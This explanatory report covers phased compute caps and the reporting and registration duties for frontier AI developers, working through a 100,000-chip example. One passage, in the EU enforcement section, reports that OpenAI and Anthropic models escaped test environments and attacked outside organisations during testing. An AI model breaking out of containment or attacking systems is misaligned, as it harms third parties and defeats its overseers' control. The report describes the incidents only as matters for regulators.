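# Phasing in compute caps and registration requirements for AI

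## What a phased compute limit consists of

A phased compute limit is a rule that restricts how much computing a company may use to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and takes effect in announced stages. In the usual design, companies first report their computing to a government, a binding limit takes effect on a later date, and the government then tightens or revises that limit. Governments have phased in environmental limits in much the same way, including those on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For AI, the reporting stage exists in some places, but binding limits exist only in bills and proposals.

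### Compute and its units

"Compute" means computing work, and also the machines that do it. To train a model, a developer runs data through a large set of numeric values, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of 2×10^21 FLOP for the language model GPT-2 and 2×10^25 for the later GPT-4, ten thousand times as much. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

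A second unit, FLOP/s, measures how many operations a chip or a group of chips performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of uninterrupted work at that speed comes to 1.9×10^20 FLOP. Real training runs fall short of the maximum speed because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of the maximum that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

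Policymakers have set thresholds in both units. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second. The model threshold applies to a project, while the cluster threshold applies to anyone who possesses enough hardware, even if they use it only to answer users' questions and not to train models. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress also used a hardware threshold, defining a "covered data center" by a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

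Companies hold chips from several makers and generations, so a regulator who wants one figure per company needs a common measure. Capacity is usually stated in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. By peak speed alone, an A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100. Memory and networking also affect how much work a chip can do, so there is some room to dispute the right ratio. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore ask companies to publish their conversion ratios along with their totals.

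### A developer with 100,000 chips

One imaginary company will serve to test each design decision. It has 100,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and it achieves 40% utilisation. Its capacity follows in three steps:

- 100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 4×10^19 FLOP/s
- 4×10^19 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day = about 29 days

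A run of 10^26 FLOP would thus occupy all the company's chips for about a month. A run the size of GPT-4's would take under six days, and one of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, just under three. Over a full year the company could perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, enough for twelve runs of 10^26. A cap on the size of a single run would therefore leave this developer free to do a great deal of other work, unlike a cap on its chips or its yearly total.

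The result depends on the assumed 40% utilisation. The same run takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%, so a regulator who knows only the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate the compute used only with a fair margin of error. The combined peak speed of the company's chips is exactly at the 10^20 threshold in the 2024 bill.

### Why regulators count compute

To act before a dangerous model exists, a government needs something it can measure in advance. Belfield points out that developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release, when someone may already have stolen the model or done harm with it. Compute can be estimated earlier. The developer in the example has to reserve its chips and schedule the 29 days in advance, so it can report the size of the run before training starts. Heim and Koessler note that counting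 operations is also cheap, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without disclosing how the model works.

Compute also roughly indicates what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. Compute predicts practical abilities less reliably. As an example of how surprising the gains from scale can be, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

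Another advantage is that few companies would be involved. Belfield expects regulation of the largest training runs to affect five to ten companies, since no others can afford them. He adds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Universities and small firms would fall below the threshold without needing to apply for an exemption.

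These arguments support a threshold that triggers scrutiny better than they support a cap. Heim and Koessler regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend using it as a first filter to select models for testing, with the test results determining which precautions the developer must take. They accept precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A cap is stricter because it stops a training run regardless of what tests of the model might have found.

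Those who favour caps mostly argue that caps would slow AI progress. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines "pacing" as delaying when AI of a given capability appears. On that view, compute matters because it contributes to progress, and a cap can be worthwhile even if it sometimes stops a harmless model. Whether readers accept a cap will depend a good deal on whether they think slowing the whole field is a proper aim.

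### Four duties that are easily confused

News coverage tends to conflate four obligations that give the government very different powers. The 29-day run in the example shows how they differ.

Under a reporting duty, the developer must give the government information, which might include the planned size of the training run, its start date and, later, the results of safety tests. The developer may then go ahead with the run. The revoked US order imposed this duty above 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about models above 10^25 operations, evaluate them and reduce their risks.

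Registration puts a company, a model, a data centre or a chip on an official list. An entry records who exists and what they hold, and it stands until something changes, whereas a company must report each time on what it has done or plans to do. Belfield proposes a registry in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier. This would let a government notice that 100,000 chips had been brought together in one place, even if their owner had reported no training run. Like reporting, registration does not by itself stop a training run, though a government can make registration a condition of operating.

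Under licensing, a developer must apply to a regulator and get approval before starting a training run. Belfield sketches how this could grow out of reporting. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit an assessment of its risks, and eventually need approval in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A licensing threshold sets no upper limit on compute, so a developer with a convincing safety case could train a model of any size.

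A cap limits the quantity of compute. It may apply to one training run, to the chips a company holds, or to the share of its compute used for a certain purpose. If the cap is 5×10^25 FLOP, the developer in the example has to end its run after about two weeks, however safe the model appears. Some caps allow exceptions by permission. These are close to licensing, but in practice they differ because exceeding the cap is prohibited by default and the developer must show why it deserves an exception.

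The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, combines several of these duties. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields, and would pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a Spanish account of the bill, "advanced" begins at 10^25 training operations, with yearly adjustments. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, gives the same figure and calls it a "hard computational ceiling", while The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* presents the bill as a permit system. Both descriptions fit, because the figure is a cap during the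 pause, when the developer in the example would have to halt any new run before the end of its third day, and becomes a licensing threshold afterwards. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute figure.

### The stages of a phase-in

A phased limit normally has six parts. A government can merge some of them or leave one out, but each does a separate job.

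| Stage | What happens | For the developer with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The government publishes the rule, the quantity it will count and the dates. | The company learns which of its planned runs the limit will affect. |
| First reports | Companies submit figures, and no limit applies yet. | It reports its chips, their hours of use and its large runs. |
| Baseline | The government fixes the past quantity from which it will calculate the limit. | A full year of normal operation gives about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. |
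| Binding date | Exceeding the limit becomes a breach. | It must keep its runs below the cap or obtain an exception. |
| Later steps | The limit changes on dates set in advance. | It plans future runs and chip purchases around the published figures. |
| Review | The government checks whether the quantity and the level still make sense. | Its next limit may differ from the one it planned for. |

The notice period is the time between the announcement and the binding date. Companies need it to change contracts and plans, but they can also use it to do what the rule will soon forbid. With six months' notice, the developer in the example could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP before the cap took effect. If the government announces that next year's compute use will be the baseline for each company's limit, a company can also raise its limit by using more that year. A flat cap, which is the same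 for every company, needs no baseline and so avoids this second problem.

Reporting comes before limits because a government cannot enforce a limit on compute use it cannot see. Lifland argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. As a first step, he therefore wants companies to disclose how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify the disclosures.

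Current proposals differ widely in their sequencing. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed disclosures every two weeks, followed by a limit on the share of a company's compute used to make AI more capable. The blog edition of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026) estimates the effects of a 15% cap starting in January 2027, which would leave about six weeks for all the earlier steps. Belfield's path from notification to approval has no dates and could take years. The Sanders-Casar bill reverses the usual order by putting the restriction before the department and its rules, and its pause has no fixed end.

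Later steps can also depend on events instead of the calendar. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a defined milestone. He anticipated a first limit and then successive ones, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other measurements. He did not specify a level or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A milestone ties the limit to the problem it is meant to solve, but companies cannot know when the next step will come.

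### The position in December 2026

Reporting duties above a compute threshold are in force, most prominently in the European Union, but no government appears to have put a binding cap on training compute into effect. The evidence for this is fairly direct for the United States and weaker for other countries, where it rests on the absence of any report of such a cap. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and in November the Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in both chambers. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported in early December that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September relies on self-regulation, and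 Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*.

Sanders, Casar and some other Democrats support limits, as do the researchers of the AI Futures Project, including Lifland, Larsen and Dean. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, support limits that the industry would agree on itself. Trump rejects limits and has spoken of a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His veto matters even after the Democrats' victories in the November elections, because overriding it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

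## Reporting and registration duties AI developers already have

Developers of the largest AI models already have to report to authorities in the European Union and California, and New York opened a register of developers in November 2026. The US federal government had its own reporting rule from late 2023 until January 2025, and Congress is considering another. Under most of these regimes, training compute determines which companies are covered.

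### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Its compute threshold covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Article 51 presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

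Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Since the company knows the size of the run in advance, the two weeks start before it passes the threshold, and the Commission may hear of the run before it begins. If the two weeks started only when the threshold was passed, the developer with 100,000 chips, which passes it on day three, would have to give notice by about day 17, twelve days before the end of a 10^26 run. The company does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the notification also serves as a simple form of registration.

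Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties that concern the models. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, including through adversarial tests, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. It must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. These extra duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open licence.

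The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Three weeks before the duties began, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision during the year before enforcement powers began as very cooperative. He is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he saw the process from the companies' side.

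Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

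Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Until then, a company may have to meet every duty for a newer model but not for an older one. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

### What the EU has enforced so far

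The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with it. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead gives "more than thirty" as the number of companies for both subjects combined, so the total is uncertain.

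A request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Compute determines which developers have to answer questions about systemic risk, but none of the questions these sources describe is about how much compute a company uses.

The Commission is looking more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic because of events last summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies for details in October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*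 (2026) reports that it received their replies on 24 November.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that formal proceedings may follow in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these powers so far.

A case against either company would first have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents, because both sets happened during internal testing and the Act contains exemptions for research. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on this. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development. The answer matters for any rule on training,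 because a training run also takes place before release. If the exemptions are read broadly, the Commission could know about a large run and still have little power over what happens during it.

### The US federal reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until late January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those trained with more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model against theft, and the results of their safety tests.

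The order required anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. The cluster had to be in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines. The developer in the example has exactly 10^20 operations per second, so it would have had to report if it kept all 100,000 chips together. With half of them in another city, each site would have had 5×10^19 operations per second and neither would have met the definition.

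In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to turn these one-off instructions into a regular system. Every quarter, companies would have notified its Bureau of Industry and Security of any large training run or cluster they had or planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. Because each notice would have covered plans for the next two quarters, most planned runs would have appeared in at least one notice before they started. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, close to Belfield's estimate of five to ten.

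The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty to report had lasted just under a year. It had rested on the president's authority alone, so a new president could end it without a vote in Congress.

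### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to set reporting duties for frontier AI developers. Its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

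The count of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model. The example's 29-day run ends at the threshold, so even a small amount of fine-tuning would bring the model within the law. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the state about a run before it starts, so California may learn of the model only when the developer releases it or reports an incident.

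New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but adds a register. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Large developers have had to register since November 2026, so the state has a list of the companies it will supervise when the remaining duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Those duties include reporting incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

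Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, before a federal draft followed in early June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 requires audits from 2028, which leaves at least a year and a half to prepare. It is practical to start audits later than publication duties because an auditor needs a published framework and some record of how the company has followed it.

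### Executive Order 14409

The current federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework for testing powerful models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than on a compute threshold.

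For the developer in the example, government testing could take about as long as training, but it would start only once there was a model to test. This framework would give the government no information about the 29-day run while it was under way.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for this language, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The article also credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The clause prevents officials from using the order as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still create a licensing system by law.

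### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The most detailed federal bill on reporting and registration is the FRONTIER Act, number H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Duties then increase with the size of the company, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

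- Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over the past 36 months. It must also publish a risk framework, undergo an independent audit every year and enter a public federal register.
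- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft from June used only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million. Adding a spending test and lowering the revenue threshold brings in companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. If the developer in the example rents each chip for $2 an hour, its 100,000 chips cost about $1.75 billion a year, or $5.3 billion over 36 months. If all of that spending is for AI development, the company qualifies as large after about seven months but stays well short of the "very large" tier unless its other development costs are high.

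The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, has its own phase-in. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks. Those developers would have to publish their frameworks and engage auditors within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the requirements would be due by 28 August 2027 and the first frameworks by 1 March 2028. If the under secretary met the deadline, companies would have about six months to write a framework once they knew what it had to contain.

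The compute threshold could also change later, but only upwards. The under secretary would review it at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, and any increase would need at least 180 days' notice. Over time, fewer models would probably need to meet the duties.

The bill's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, longer than the example's training run, and a final order 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million a day for breaching the reporting duties.

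The main dispute over the bill is about its limits on state law. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected to the June draft because, he said, it turned a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

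On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a summary of a revised proposal that would keep stronger state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to these changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

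Trahan had not published the text of the new version by 29 November. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte still hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on testing, audits and disclosure. His existing AI Kill Switch Act sets its compute threshold in dollars, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day run costs about $139 million, exceeding the training-cost threshold.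 If the price fell below about $1.44, the same run would fall short of the threshold.

### The dates side by side

| Regime | Adopted or proposed | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Reports due from late January 2024; revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
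| US Commerce Department proposal | September 2024 | Quarterly reports, never in force |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Duties and penalties from 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Registration from November 2026; other duties from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Voluntary framework due by 1 August 2026 |
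| US FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | Federal requirements 180 days after enactment; frameworks and audits after one year |

The later dates in the table all add disclosure, checking or stronger penalties, and none reduces the amount of compute a company may use. The developer in the example could spend 289 days, about four-fifths of its yearly capacity, on a single run of 10^27 FLOP. It would have to notify the Commission if it meant to sell the model in the EU, and file reports in California and New York, but the size of the run alone would not break any of these laws. The Commission's power to restrict a model and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could stop the developer, but both depend on a finding about a particular model, not on the amount of compute used.

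Legislators who want a cap can therefore borrow the thresholds, registers and reporting channels of these laws, but the timing is harder to copy. The EU's duties for developers took effect a year before its power to fine them. That delay does little harm when the duty is to disclose, because a company that publishes a poor summary in the first year can correct it in the second. The delay would matter more for a compute cap, because a company that exceeded the cap during that year would still have the model it had trained.

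## Choosing what to count

Before legislators set a level or a date, they have to decide what the rule will count. The main candidates are the operations used to train one model, the operations a company performs in a period such as a year, and the computing capacity it has installed. For the developer with 100,000 chips, these come to 10^26 FLOP for the 29-day run, about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the year, and a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. The European Union, California and New York all count operations per model. This measure is the easiest to connect to a particular model, but it has become harder to define as developers do more of their computing outside the main training run.

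### Three quantities compared

| Quantity | Who holds the data | When the figure is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train one model | The developer; a cloud company can confirm the chip-hours | As an estimate before training, more exactly afterwards | Experiments, and use of the finished model |
| Operations by one company in a period | The developer and every cloud company it rents from | At the end of the period | What the operations were for |
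| Installed capacity | Chip owners, data-centre operators and chip sellers | When the chips arrive | Whether and how the company uses the chips |

Counting compute per model suits duties that apply to individual models, such as testing before release. The hard part is deciding which compute to count toward a model, because developers run experiments before the main training run and train the model further after it.

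A company-wide total avoids that problem because it includes everything, and much of the data already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that cloud companies already record each customer's chip type, chip-hours, power draw and network use, partly for billing and partly to detect fraud. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, and none sees the chips a developer owns, so a regulator would have to add up figures from several sources. Electricity meters offer a rough check, although they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

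A total also combines the compute used for research with the compute used to serve customers. If use of the developer's chatbot doubled, the company could reach a yearly limit without training anything new. Some proposals therefore limit only the share of compute that a company uses for research.

Installed capacity is the earliest figure a regulator can get, and inspectors can physically count the chips. But idle chips count as much as busy ones. The revoked US order set a minimum connection speed of 100 gigabits per second, which at least excluded chips connected too slowly to train one model together.

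Proposals for international agreements often combine several quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Scher's, the strictest of the four, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on later training, and require licensing or monitoring for hardware from 16 H100s upwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Aguirre would each allow runs up to 10^27 FLOP, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25, and add limits on processing speed. The 29-day run would be illegal under the first two proposals and need supervision under the other two.

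### Two ways to estimate training compute

There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) now provide one for the EU. They do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate a model's compute before the main training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, monitor the total afterwards.

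The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of use in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

The architecture-based method starts from the model. For many language models, the annex gives this approximation:

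C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass). One of the annex's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

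The annex works each of its eight examples by only one method, so a comparison needs an invented case. Suppose that the developer uses its 29-day run to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

- Hardware: 100,000 chips × 2.5×10^6 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 1.0×10^26 FLOP
- Architecture: 6 × 5×10^11 parameters × 3×10^13 tokens = 9.0×10^25 FLOP

The results differ by only about 10%, but the first is at the 10^26 threshold used in California and New York, and the second is below it. Much of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. If the developer assumes 50%, as the Commission does in its hardware examples, the first figure rises to 1.25×10^26, which is 39% above the architecture-based result. At 30%, it falls to 7.5×10^25, about 17% below that result.

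Some of the gap may arise because the methods count different things. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations instead of storing the results. The guidelines allow developers to leave these repetitions out, but a utilisation figure based on everything the chips did would include them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight, a third more. The architecture formula applies only to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula gives too high a figure for them if P is the total number of parameters.

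The guidelines accept any method as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. Every figure in the example is within 30% of 10^26, so the company could report 1.0×10^26 in each case. That tolerance does little harm when the threshold triggers only a notification and some testing, but it matters more with a cap. If the cap were 10^26 and the margin 30%, a regulator could be sure of compliance only when a company reported less than about 7.7×10^25. A law that sets a cap should therefore prescribe one method and define utilisation.

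A compute threshold should also specify how to count operations of different precision. Modern AI chips work faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches to shorter numbers reaches the threshold in fewer days.

### Which computing belongs to a model

Both formulas are simplest to apply to pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Developers then train the model further, and they may use other models to produce some of the training data. The Commission generally says that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 includes the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model.

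| Activity | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts, even after release | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are publicly accessible | The definition does not mention it |
| Distillation | The new model's training counts, but not the training of the model it learns from | The definition does not mention it |
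| Tests and exploratory research | Need not count | The definition does not mention them |
| Computation at the time of use | Outside the training count | Outside the training count |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted to favour the attempts that score well, has changed the most. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count pretraining alone, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. For the developer in the example, 1% would take its chips seven hours and 14% would take four days. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* later found that the compute for training models to reason had grown much faster than pretraining compute. Epoch AI expected that tripling this later training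 would soon require almost tripling the whole budget. Counting pretraining alone would then miss much of the compute.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The guidelines include the compute used to generate it, even for data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose that the 500-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens for its own further training. Generating text requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 10^25 FLOP and raises the architecture-based total from 9×10^25 to 10^26. The developer must include this compute in the EU, but it is less clear whether it counts in California.

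In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate an existing model. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the existing model need not count towards the new one. A distilled model with a low count can therefore be more capable than other models with the same count, because it has benefited from a much larger training run. Including the existing model's compute would also cause a problem, since a small model for phones could then have the same count as the frontier model it learned from.

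Regulators must decide when fine-tuning turns a model into a new one. The Commission treats everything the developer does after pretraining starts as part of the same model, so fine-tuning adds to the model's compute total and may push it over the threshold after release. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a cutoff. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3×10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, while using fewer would have produced only a derivative of the original. A cap on each model would need a similar cutoff so that developers could tell whether an update had its own compute allowance.

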